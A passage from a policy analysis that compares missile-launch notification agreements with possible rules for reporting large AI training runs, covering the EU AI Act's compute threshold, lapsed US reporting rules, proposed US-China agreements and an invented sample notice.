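Many of its terms match those of the memorandum that the United States and Russia signed in December 2000 but never carried out. The table draws on Alberque and colleagues' summaries of both.

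| Term | US-Russian memorandum, 2000 | Russia-China agreement, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles covered | Those that fly more than 500 km and rise above 500 km | Those with a range above 2,000 km, in certain directions |
| Space rockets | Yes, including launches from other countries | Yes, including launches from other countries |
| When to send the notice | Between 30 days and 24 hours ahead | Between 30 days and 24 hours ahead |
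| How long the notice is valid | Four days, with extensions possible | 14 days |
| Report after the launch | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours |
| Outcome | Never in operation | Extended to December 2030 |

China must notify Russia of missiles it fires west, north-west, north or north-east, and Russia must notify China of those it fires east, north-east, south or south-east. Russia must therefore notify China when it fires an ICBM east from a range near the Arctic to Kamchatka, even though the missile never leaves Russia. The agreement does not require China to tell Russia about a missile fired south-east over the Pacific.

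This rule resembles Article 4 of the 1971 agreement, but it is much clearer because it names compass directions. It also doesn't exempt missiles that stay within the launching country.

A notice gives the type of vehicle, the launch area, the date, and the time, which the 1988 agreement does not require. For a launch at sea, the sender names the body of water or the quadrant of the ocean, a rule the negotiators copied from the 1988 agreement. The notice also includes where a ballistic missile or its warheads are expected to land, or the heading of a space rocket.

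The agreement treats launches less than five minutes apart as simultaneous and launches within an hour of each other as nearly simultaneous. In either case, the sender can cover the group with one notice or send a separate notice for each missile.

The agreement's oddest provision lets each country leave some launches unannounced. In the first five years, each could omit one, though the summary by Alberque and colleagues is unclear on whether that meant one in total or one a year. After that, each may omit two a year. The agreement first ran for ten years and now ends on 16 December 2030, which suggests that it took effect in December 2010 and that the higher allowance has applied since about the end of 2015.

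The exemption probably made the agreement easier for a secretive military to accept, but it makes the notices less useful. Under the 1988 agreement, an ICBM launch without notice is a violation, so a warning crew has reason to worry. Under the Russia-China agreement, a Russian crew can't tell whether an unannounced launch is a violation or one of the two permitted exceptions, so the missing notice means less. The exemption would matter most in a crisis, when a country might prefer to keep a launch secret and the other side would most want to hear about it.

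The rule based on launch direction is also becoming outdated. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travels part of the way around the Earth in orbit before coming down. Alberque and colleagues point out that such a weapon could reach Russia after a launch in the opposite direction. The direction rule would not require notice of that launch if the weapon counts as a ballistic missile, though the agreement's rules on space rockets might, depending on how China classified the launch.

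Notices under this agreement are also confidential, so its record is no easier to check than that of the 1988 agreement. The best public evidence that it has held is that both governments chose to extend it. They agreed on the extension in December 2020, and Russia's lower house of parliament approved it in 2021, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement Entered into Force*.

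### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan signed their agreement on 3 October 2005, seven years after both tested nuclear weapons. Each must announce flight tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles at least 72 hours before a five-day launch window. Unlike the other agreements, this one also restricts the tests themselves. Launch sites and flight paths must stay at least 40 kilometres from the border and the Line of Control in Kashmir, and missiles must land at least 75 kilometres from both. These distances make sense because the countries are neighbours, and a missile that strays slightly could land in the other country within minutes.

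The notices go between foreign ministries and embassies, as did the Norwegian message that got lost in 1995. The 72-hour deadline gives officials more time to pass a notice on.

The agreement was renewed in 2011 and has survived, but compliance has been patchy. Military and civilian officials in both capitals told one researcher on the study by Alberque and colleagues about launches that the other country should have announced and did not. Outsiders can't verify these one-sided complaints, but no one has reported even this much about compliance with the 1988 agreement.

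It also leaves out cruise missiles, which fly under power through the atmosphere. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed. India didn't use its hotlines to warn Pakistan, and acknowledged the accident two days later at a press conference. Advance notice could not have helped because nobody had planned the launch, but a prompt incident report could have.

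### Why China has no agreement with the United States

China has an agreement with Russia to exchange launch notices but no similar agreement with the United States. This is partly because of geography. Chinese tests do not normally fly east toward America, and American tests over the Pacific do not threaten Chinese territory, so neither country has had the reason Russia had for seeking its agreement with China.

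China also objects on political grounds. Its officials have argued that the United States and Russia should first cut their far larger arsenals, and that launch notices should be part of wider arms control. Beijing also worries that notices would help the United States collect intelligence, and that safer relations would encourage it to take more risks in East Asia. Alberque and colleagues suggest that China may not want to draw attention to how many tests it conducts. According to a Pentagon report they cite, China tested more ballistic missiles in 2021 than the rest of the world combined.

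China has also cut off military talks to show displeasure. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended all defence meetings with the United States. A launch agreement would have to survive such suspensions, and the two countries' existing arrangements give little reason to expect that it would. Their 2014 memorandum on military activities, for example, creates no specific duty to announce anything.

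On 25 September 2024 China fired an ICBM more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test over that ocean since 1980. It said it had informed "relevant countries" beforehand. Maloney reports that the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the Japanese coast guard received 24 hours' notice, and Alberque and colleagues add France to the list. French Polynesia complained that nobody had told it. Coast guards normally handle warnings to ships, so Japan may have received a hazard notice rather than a launch notice like those the United States and Russia exchange.

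A Pentagon spokesperson called China's notice to Washington "a step in the right direction". Two months later the United States told China in advance about a test of its Minuteman ICBM. Each notice was voluntary and covered a single launch, and neither government promised to announce future launches.

Maloney proposes to turn the practice into an agreement. Each country would announce every launch of a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres or more at least 24 hours ahead, with the launch and impact locations. The talks would not cover limits on Chinese weapons, and the United States would keep sending notices even if China did not reciprocate. She illustrates the danger of an unexpected launch with a 1980 test in which the Soviet Union launched four SLBMs. One appeared on American sensors to be heading for the United States, and officials held an emergency conference to assess the threat.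 The Soviet Union had no duty to announce every SLBM launch until 1988.

The example works for notices in general but less well for China, whose missiles usually fly the other way. Her proposal would also require more of Beijing than its agreement with Russia does. The proposal covers launches in every direction and makes no allowance for unannounced ones, so China would have to tell Washington about tests that it doesn't have to report to Moscow.

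Alberque and colleagues argue that China would give up less than it fears, because it already publishes hazard notices for many missile tests and space launches. They suggest starting with a political declaration about avoiding misunderstandings and reviving a working group on crisis communication, then moving to practical steps. They consider a three-way agreement with Russia almost certain to fail, because Russia insists that any such talks include Britain and France.

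In August 2026 the United States, joined by more than 40 other states, called on every country that has ballistic missiles to announce launches a day ahead, according to RT's *США и ещё 40 стран призвали предупреждать о запусках ракет за сутки* (2026). The call covered ICBMs, SLBMs and space rockets. Russia's foreign ministry described it as unrealistic and muddled, according to Lenta.ru's *Стала известна реакция России на предложение США сообщать о запусках ракет* (2026). The ministry also said that Russia did not consider the call addressed to it, according to Deita.ru's *Это не про Россию* (2026). It may have meant that Russia already sends such notices to the governments that matter to it. Russia has kept a bilateral duty to give notice for decades, but it was unwilling to endorse a general one that came from Washington.

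Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen that November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik. China has supported similar general statements before, including one in 2022 by all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but has avoided committing to announce its launches routinely.

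### Do narrow agreements last longer?

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. The cases roughly fit this conclusion, but there are only about half a dozen, and they differ in many ways besides breadth.

The Russia-China agreement is the hardest to reconcile with the claim. It has lasted even though, like the failed memorandum of 2000, it covers space rockets and requires reports after launches, both of which go well beyond the 1988 agreement. It is narrower than the memorandum in some ways, since it has a higher range threshold and allows exceptions. It also had no joint centre to pay for and no dispute over missile defence attached to it. With only these two agreements to compare, nobody can say which difference mattered most.

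The narrow agreements also required less. To comply with the 1988 agreement, a government sends a short message the day before a launch. The Joint Data Exchange Center needed a building, a permanent staff and a stream of data from secret sensors. Unsurprisingly, the easier promise lasted longer, but we can't tell from that whether it prevented more danger, because a false alarm that a notice prevents leaves hardly any trace.

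The less successful agreements fell short in different ways. The joint centre never opened. The Hague Code still operates and has gained about 50 members, but its record is poor and important countries have not joined. NATO and Russia linked radar stations from Norway to Turkey to share data on hijacked aircraft. They declared the system operational in 2011 but abandoned it in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. The technology evidently worked, but the system did not survive the political break, whereas the 1988 agreement did.

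Narrow agreements do not always hold well either. Compliance with the one between India and Pakistan has been patchy. From 2001, guidelines that limited the range of South Korea's missiles also required it to give the United States advance notice of its missile tests. The two governments ended the range limits in 2021, and it is unknown whether South Korea still gives notice.

A shared worry may better explain why some agreements have held than their narrow scope does. Alberque and colleagues list it among the conditions for success, along with early-warning systems that face the other country and a preference for predictability over secrecy. Washington and Moscow met these conditions in 1988, and Russia's concern about Chinese tests led to the 2009 agreement. The United States and China have met them only in part. That could change as missile ranges grow and China builds its own early-warning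 system, because Chinese crews would then also have to interpret American launches within minutes.

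## Who must already report large training runs and new models to a government?

When the United States announces a missile launch to Russia, it is reporting on its own armed forces. Private companies carry out most of the largest AI training runs, so a government could announce one abroad only if the company had told it first. The European Union has the clearest rule requiring companies to do this, and the United States had such a rule for less than fifteen months. Most other reporting duties in force in late 2026 concern a model's release or an incident that has already happened.

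### The European rule

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and puts extra duties on those with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Companies can estimate this number before training, when a model's capabilities can't yet be measured.

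According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, without delay and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that knows its model will meet the threshold therefore cannot wait until it does.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company should know that its model will pass the threshold. Developers allocate chips to a large run well before it begins, so they should estimate the total compute before starting pre-training. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins. If it is below, the company must keep counting during and after training, and notify the Commission if the total is going to pass the threshold. The guidelines are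 not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

In a short notice, the company gives its estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it calculated it. Under the guidelines, it does not have to give the start date, the location of the data centre or the purpose of the model. A launch notice under the 1988 agreement gives a date and two places but very little about the missile. The notices differ because the Commission needs to know which companies owe extra safety duties, while a warning crew needs to match a message to a radar track.

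A company can also argue in its notice that the model is not among the most advanced, despite its size. It should include forecasts of the model's test scores, and the Commission "strongly" advises adding the architecture, the number of parameters and details of the training data. A company that contests the label will therefore reveal far more than one that accepts it. Promised safeguards do not count as an argument, and the extra duties continue while the Commission decides.

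If a company doesn't report a model, the Commission can add the model to the class on its own initiative and fine the company. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class, while protecting trade secrets.

### What the European notice leaves out

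Developers must add up the computing used for pre-training, later fine-tuning and making private synthetic data, including data they throw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Developers can leave out evaluations, failed experiments whose results they discard, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. Because of this last exclusion, a small model could gain a good deal of ability from a very large one and still fall below the threshold.

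The guidelines treat everything a company does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the company must keep assessing risk throughout. But it does not seem to need to file a new notice when it puts an already notified model through another long round of training. The 1988 agreement, by contrast, requires a new notice for every launch. The difference matters because much of the danger may come from this later work on a model, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argued.

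According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute.

The duty also depends on where a company means to sell. It covers models that companies place on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. The FAQ includes internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The duty might not cover a model that a developer trains only for research or only for customers outside the EU. The same is true of a model that a foreign armed force trains for itself, since the force would not be supplying anything commercially in Europe.

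Within those limits, the rule also applies to companies based outside the EU. An American developer planning a large model for worldwide release must tell the European Commission about it. No current federal rule requires the developer to tell the US government, though it may well do so voluntarily.

### Filing and enforcement

Companies send these notices through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They also use it to submit their safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, so it gets regular use, like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

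The duty began on 2 August 2025. Companies that were training a systemic-risk model for the EU market on that day, or planning to, had two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Companies with models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, used its new powers to send its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler represents AI companies before the regulator and is more likely to be right.

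One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, Mondaq reports. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to the news site Arab48. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Most of these inquiries concern finished models and past events. It is less clear how strictly the Commission will enforce the two-week deadline for new training runs.

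The threshold is in dispute. France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise it to spare their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold on its own, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. By then, observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A low threshold gives the Commission more notices to read, and a smaller share of them concern frontier models.

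### How late a notice can be

The Commission's guidelines give a formula for estimating training compute from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed the chips achieve. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. Dividing a threshold by that speed gives the time the company needs to reach the threshold.

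The table also shows when a notice would be due if the company had two weeks after the run crossed the threshold, and how much computing the run would have used by then if it was still going.

| Threshold | Run crosses it after | Notice due by | Compute used by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 days | Day 17 | 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | Day 43 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
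| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145 days | Day 159 | 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

If the company plans to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP in all, training will take 145 days. With a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the government learns of the run when it is at most 12% complete, which leaves months to ask questions. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the run may be 30% complete before the government learns of it. If the threshold equals the size of the run, the notice can arrive two weeks after training has ended.

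Runs that only just exceed a threshold are the most likely to finish before notice is due. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would take this company 35 days. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the notice would not be due until day 43, eight days after the run finished.

A reporting deadline that seems prompt today will give less warning as data centres add chips. A company with a million chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours and complete the 5 × 10^26 run in two weeks, so its notice of having crossed 10^25 would be due just as the run ended.

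A duty based on planning avoids most of this. If the company's managers approve the run three months ahead and already know its size, the notice is due about eleven weeks before training starts. But the European wording does not guarantee any warning before then. A company might settle on its estimate the day before training begins, and its notice would not be due until day 13. By then the 100,000 chips would have performed 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the threshold. The words "without delay" should prevent this, but they are harder to enforce than a date. The 1988 agreement sets its deadline by counting back from the launch, so a notice that arrives after the launch is plainly a breach.

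Notice at the planning stage also depends on honest and reasonably accurate estimates. The guidelines accept an error of 30%, so a company could estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, send no notice and end up using 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have to notify the Commission once it saw that the model was going to cross the threshold. But with the 100,000 chips above, the run would take less than three and a half days, so the notice could easily come after the run had ended.

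If companies had to report a run only after it crossed the threshold, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would delay the report by 26 days in this example. If companies report their plans instead, France and Germany could have their higher threshold without delaying notice of the runs it still covers, provided that companies estimate properly before they start.

### The American duty that came and went

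The United States had a rule for planned runs before the EU did. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, including planned runs. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, proposed a rule that would have required these reports quarterly.

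The bureau also wanted to know how developers protected their models. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes the bureau's explanation that an attacker might disable or manipulate a model, and that the government could not rely on one without knowing how well the company had secured it. The government wanted this information for its own use rather than to reassure a rival.

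Quarterly reports suit slow processes, but a training run above the order's threshold could finish within a quarter. The company with 100,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 91 days, three times the threshold. If companies had reported only current work, a run could have begun and ended between two reports without appearing in either. The reports also covered planned runs, which closed much of that gap as long as companies knew their plans a quarter ahead.

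President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and the quarterly rule never took effect. A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it the same way. A foreign government relying on American notices based on such an order would have lost them immediately, whereas leaving the 1988 agreement takes 12 months.

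### What the United States and China require now

As of October 2026, no federal law or regulation specifically required American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Lee and Hedlin's Project Syndicate commentary that month, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Two bills that would add federal rules, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, had stalled in Congress. A month before the commentary, Trump and Xi Jinping had apparently agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

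California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety report on a new model by the time they release it and to tell the state about serious incidents afterwards. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also centres on safety plans and incident reports. Neither law centres on notice of training runs, and a safety report published on the day of release gives foreign governments only public information.

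Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump in September 2026. Lee and Hedlin point out that the companies promise in it to find and fix safety problems, but not to report them to a regulator or meet any deadline. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report breaches, cyberattacks and other incidents, but it is not a regulator, and someone else would have to make its recommendations enforceable.

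Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also describes a 2026 executive order under which companies are to work with the government on the risks of their models. Lee and Hedlin urge the White House to publish its current framework for testing frontier models and make it binding, which suggests that in October it was neither public nor binding. Officials may be hearing about planned runs under such arrangements. But a company that shares its plans voluntarily can stop, and officials would find it hard to promise another country information they have no right to demand.

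China has more authority over its companies and uses it mainly at release. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. More recently the regulator has demanded safety tests, records that trace a model's origin, and protection against loss of control, according to Lee and Hedlin. Officials have also visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. None of these measures is a general requirement to announce a training run before it starts.

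Lee and Hedlin argue that neither government gets the information a bilateral incident channel would need, though for different reasons. The United States doesn't legally require developers to report it, and also spends little on testing. Its main federal AI testing agency has a budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

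China could impose a reporting duty quickly, but its expertise is scattered. Several ministries share supervision of AI, and some lack technical staff. Many of the people with the most experience work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or internal records. Under one proposal, the Cyberspace Administration would define what companies must report, and technical bodies would check the tests.

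Their argument is about incidents and applies only partly to notices of training runs. An incident report requires judgment about what happened, how serious it was and whether it could happen again, so an official without technical help might pass on something misleading. A notice giving the size and start date of a planned run requires much less expertise, because the company can fill in a form from its own plan. The Chinese weakness would therefore matter less for advance notice, while the American one matters more because several US states at least require incident reports.

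Current thinking concentrates heavily on release. For example, Lee and Hedlin recommend as a possible template a voluntary scheme that applies only to models that already exist. Under this scheme, the Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia have begun to sort models into three groups. The developer can publish "green" models in full, releases "yellow" ones in stages or to approved researchers, and holds back "red" ones for review.

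### What developers could tell their governments before training

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models, including before and during training as appropriate, and to be open about how they did so. If publishing the details would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, they would share them with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. The companies did not specify which facts they would share before a training run, and Belfield proposes eight to include.

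| What the company shares before training | What it would help a government do | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Schedule evaluators and cyber defenders | Public or government, after weighing commercial harm |
| Expected compute in FLOP | See whether the run will pass a threshold | Public or government, after weighing commercial harm |
| Description of the training data, such as biological sequences | Judge particular risks, including weapons | Public or government, after weighing commercial harm |
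| Expected capabilities and closeness to risk thresholds | Prepare for new dangers | Public or government, after weighing commercial harm |
| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Check that the company is looking for surprises | Public, without details that would help attackers |
| Location, owner, energy source and capacity of the computing cluster | Confirm that no large run is secret | Public in part; full details to government if publicity is risky |
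| Physical, staff and cyber security | Help protect the model from theft or sabotage | Full details to government, a general assurance to the public |
| Internal and outside evaluators, with their time and resources | See whether testing will be thorough | Mostly public |

The list includes the date and place that the European notice leaves out. It also lets officials check one entry against another. Suppose a company declares a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that will take 30 days on 100,000 of the chips described earlier. Those chips could perform only about 10^26 FLOP in that time, so the company has made a mistake, has more chips than it declared, or plans to train for longer. Belfield would also compare dataset size and expected capabilities, because researchers have found fairly regular relationships between computing power, data and performance. But these are forecasts, and training can produce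 surprises, so he also wants companies to say how they will watch for them.

Belfield thinks the extra work would be small, because a company about to spend heavily on a long training run already knows when and where it will take place, and should already have risk assessments if it is keeping its Seoul promises. That seems right for dates and compute. Describing the training data usefully or forecasting dangerous capabilities takes more effort, and the company has some reason to word both vaguely.

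Companies may object that disclosing dates and compute would let competitors guess their costs and release plans, and perhaps rush out a rival model first. Belfield takes this objection seriously but leaves it unresolved, and asks for commercial harm to be weighed against public benefit case by case. Reporting to a government partly avoids the problem, since competitors need not see the information. It also avoids the antitrust problem that could arise if rival companies exchanged the same information privately.

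He is less worried about revealing where a run takes place. He thinks a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense mainly for training, and satellite images can show its power supply, so outsiders will increasingly be able to guess where runs happen. He may be too confident, since companies can also use large clusters to serve customers.

The paper appeared in January 2025, the month Trump revoked the American order, and it counts that order among the rules already in force. Without the order, an American company decides how much of the list to show its government before a run. Belfield names only the public and trusted actors, such as home governments, as recipients. If the American or Chinese government did receive all eight items, it would still have to decide which of them to share with the other.

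## How would states notify each other of training runs and releases, and could they check?

Governments do not yet appear to notify one another of planned training runs, though the idea has been proposed. The United States and China came closest in late September 2026, when they agreed to keep talking about advanced AI and to set up the incident channel. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts thought the two governments might be able to report incidents to each other but did not expect full discussions of AI governance. Advance notice would require more of them, because each would have to inform its rival even when nothing had gone wrong.

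### Notice alone, or notice with a limit

Under the 1988 agreement, a government that announces a missile launch is free to go ahead with it. Writers on AI disagree about whether the same should apply to training runs.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement that doesn't limit the size of training runs. The United States and China would each declare in advance any run that uses more than a set amount of computing on the chips the agreement covers. A run above that amount would be a breach unless the government had declared it and accepted monitoring.

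National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that reveal whether anyone has tampered with them. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with lists of chips and other evidence. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for controlled access to the site. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

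Daley uses this case to show where the difficulties lie, not as a plan to adopt directly. A real agreement would need the help of other countries that host chips and cloud services. He also assumes that both governments want warning of the other's progress more than they want to hide their own. That may not be true of a government that expects a short lead to become permanent.

The draft treaty mentioned earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. An appendix outlines six stages by which governments might reach such a treaty, presented as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. In stage two, the United States and China would "pre-notify" each other of major training runs and deployments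 above agreed thresholds. Once a year they would also exchange confidential descriptions of their most consequential systems, including each system's purpose and hardware, and the location and capacity of the data centres. They would not share their algorithms or model weights (the numbers that training produces).

Stage two contains no cap, but the finished treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require a report before any run above 10^22. The report would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so the report would work more like a licence application than a launch notice. The limits are also low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the cap.

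Other proposals aim mainly to prevent large training runs, and notifying rivals matters much less in them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of computing, with new communication channels as a supporting measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that would prevent training runs above a threshold, either by restricting access to the hardware or by controlling how it operates.

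Some AI companies also want more than notice. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", according to the Center for American Progress. Under coordinated pacing, companies would agree on how fast to advance, whereas notice alone doesn't limit how fast a company or government can go.

Several policy institutes would start with something looser than a duty to give notice. Brookings recommends a regular exchange of information, plans and research on model risks, in which neither government trades concessions. Restrictions on releases might follow once the two governments trust each other a little more. The plans exchanged could include upcoming runs, though mentioning a plan at a meeting is much less demanding than a notice duty with a threshold and a deadline. An article published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and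 Strategy suggests starting with misuse by terrorists, criminals and other nonstate actors, including measures to reduce cyber incidents that involve AI. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. These would be useful for either a notice duty or a cap.

Sceptics doubt that any binding version is achievable. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published an argument that enforceable, mutually binding agreements are "probably not possible right now", and that each country should reduce AI risks for its own reasons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects that both governments treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap, when it is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories and talent. That objection is stronger against a cap than against notice, because a notice duty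 doesn't require anyone to count weapons. But both governments would still need to define the event that requires notice, and a training run is harder to define than a launch.

A rule that required notice but set no limits might also be easier for the Trump administration to accept. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the same meeting, he and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but neither government put this into a written statement. A notice duty would have to be in writing, because the officials sending the messages would need a set threshold and deadline.

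### A draft notice for a training run

Neither Daley's case nor the staged plan specifies what form the notice would take. The 1988 agreement, as published by the U.S. Department of State, provides a starting model.

Suppose the company with 100,000 chips from the earlier example is American and plans its 145-day run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for spring 2027. Suppose also that the United States and China have agreed to announce every run above 10^26 FLOP at least 30 days ahead, and that an American law requires the company to tell the US government first. The last column below shows the notice the US government might then send to China. The agreement, the deadline and all the entries are invented.

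| Entry | Launch notice under the 1988 agreement | Invented notice of a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Nuclear Risk Reduction Center | US government office named in the agreement |
| Time sent | At least 24 hours ahead | 1 March 2027 |
| Start | Planned launch date | Between 5 and 18 April 2027 |
| Expected length | None | Four to six months |
| Size | None | Between 3 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP |
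| Location | Launch area, or a quarter of an ocean for a submarine | Central United States |
| Impact area | Coordinates | None |
| Purpose | None | New general-purpose model for commercial use |
| Validity | Four days, counting from the launch date | Until the run ends or reaches 10^27 FLOP, and no later than 18 October 2027 |
| Changes | No message for a cancellation or a delay within the four days | Message when the run starts, stops for more than 30 days or ends; new notice if it leaves the start window or size band |

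The size band works like the impact area in a launch notice. It gives Beijing a rough idea of how large the run will be while leaving the company room to adjust its plans. The location is vague for the same reason a submarine's is, although a data centre with 100,000 chips is much harder to hide.

A day's notice of a missile launch is enough for a warning crew, which will see the missile anyway. A government needs longer to ask questions about a training run or prepare its computer networks for a more capable model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty would require 14 days' notice just to move AI chips from one place to another. A month's notice seems reasonable for a five-month training run, since the company has to reserve the chips well ahead.

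The stated purpose is the weakest entry in the notice, because Beijing could not check it and a model trained for commercial use could later help an armed force plan operations. The 1988 agreement does not require launch notices to state a purpose, and negotiators could leave it out of AI notices too.

If a faulty power supply delays the start from 12 April to 16 April, Washington sends no new notice because the run still begins within the window, but if the delay lasts until 25 April, it must send one. If the company decides in July to extend the run to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, Washington must announce the larger size before the total passes 10^27 FLOP.

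### Where a training run differs from a launch

A missile launches once and lands within an hour. The hypothetical training run, if it starts on 12 April, will end in early September, and the company may change its plans several times before then.

The length of a training run also makes it harder for other states to tell whether an announced run has gone ahead. When a missile test is cancelled, Russian crews see no missile and return to normal within days. But a data centre may draw just as much power for other work after a training run is cancelled, so Beijing could not tell whether the run had begun. The draft therefore requires messages at the start and end of each run. The 1988 agreement has no such requirement, but Russia and China already report missile launches to each other after they happen.

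Developers can also pause a run for, say, a month, return to a copy of the model saved earlier in training, and continue with different data. Without an end date, one notice could cover years of intermittent work. The draft limits this by setting an end date and a maximum number of FLOP.

Splitting a run is a more serious problem. The company could divide its 5 × 10^26 FLOP into six runs of about 8.3 × 10^25, each starting from the model the previous run produced, and all six would fall below the 10^26 threshold. The two governments could prevent this by counting all the computing that goes into a model from the start of its training, as the European guidelines do.

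That rule works less well if several companies, or data centres in several countries, split the work. Daley distinguishes this from hiding a data centre. Monitors might know about every site and still fail to work out that the pieces belonged to one model. If some sites were in a third country, Washington and Beijing might both lack the right to see the records.

After the first stage of training, a developer often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Suppose the company uses another 2 × 10^26 FLOP on this. The total is now 7 × 10^26, still within the announced band, so the draft requires no new notice. Yet the model may become good at breaking into computers during this stage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models,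 a tenth of its limit for new ones. A notice agreement could likewise require a new notice for any later stage above 10^25 FLOP.

Daley points out that a model can also gain capabilities without a new training run, because reasoning models do better on some problems when they use more computing power on each answer. Under a duty based on training, a company could let a model it announced a year ago work a hundred times longer on every problem without notifying anyone. The staged plan partly closes this gap by covering deployments as well.

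### Finding a run that nobody announced

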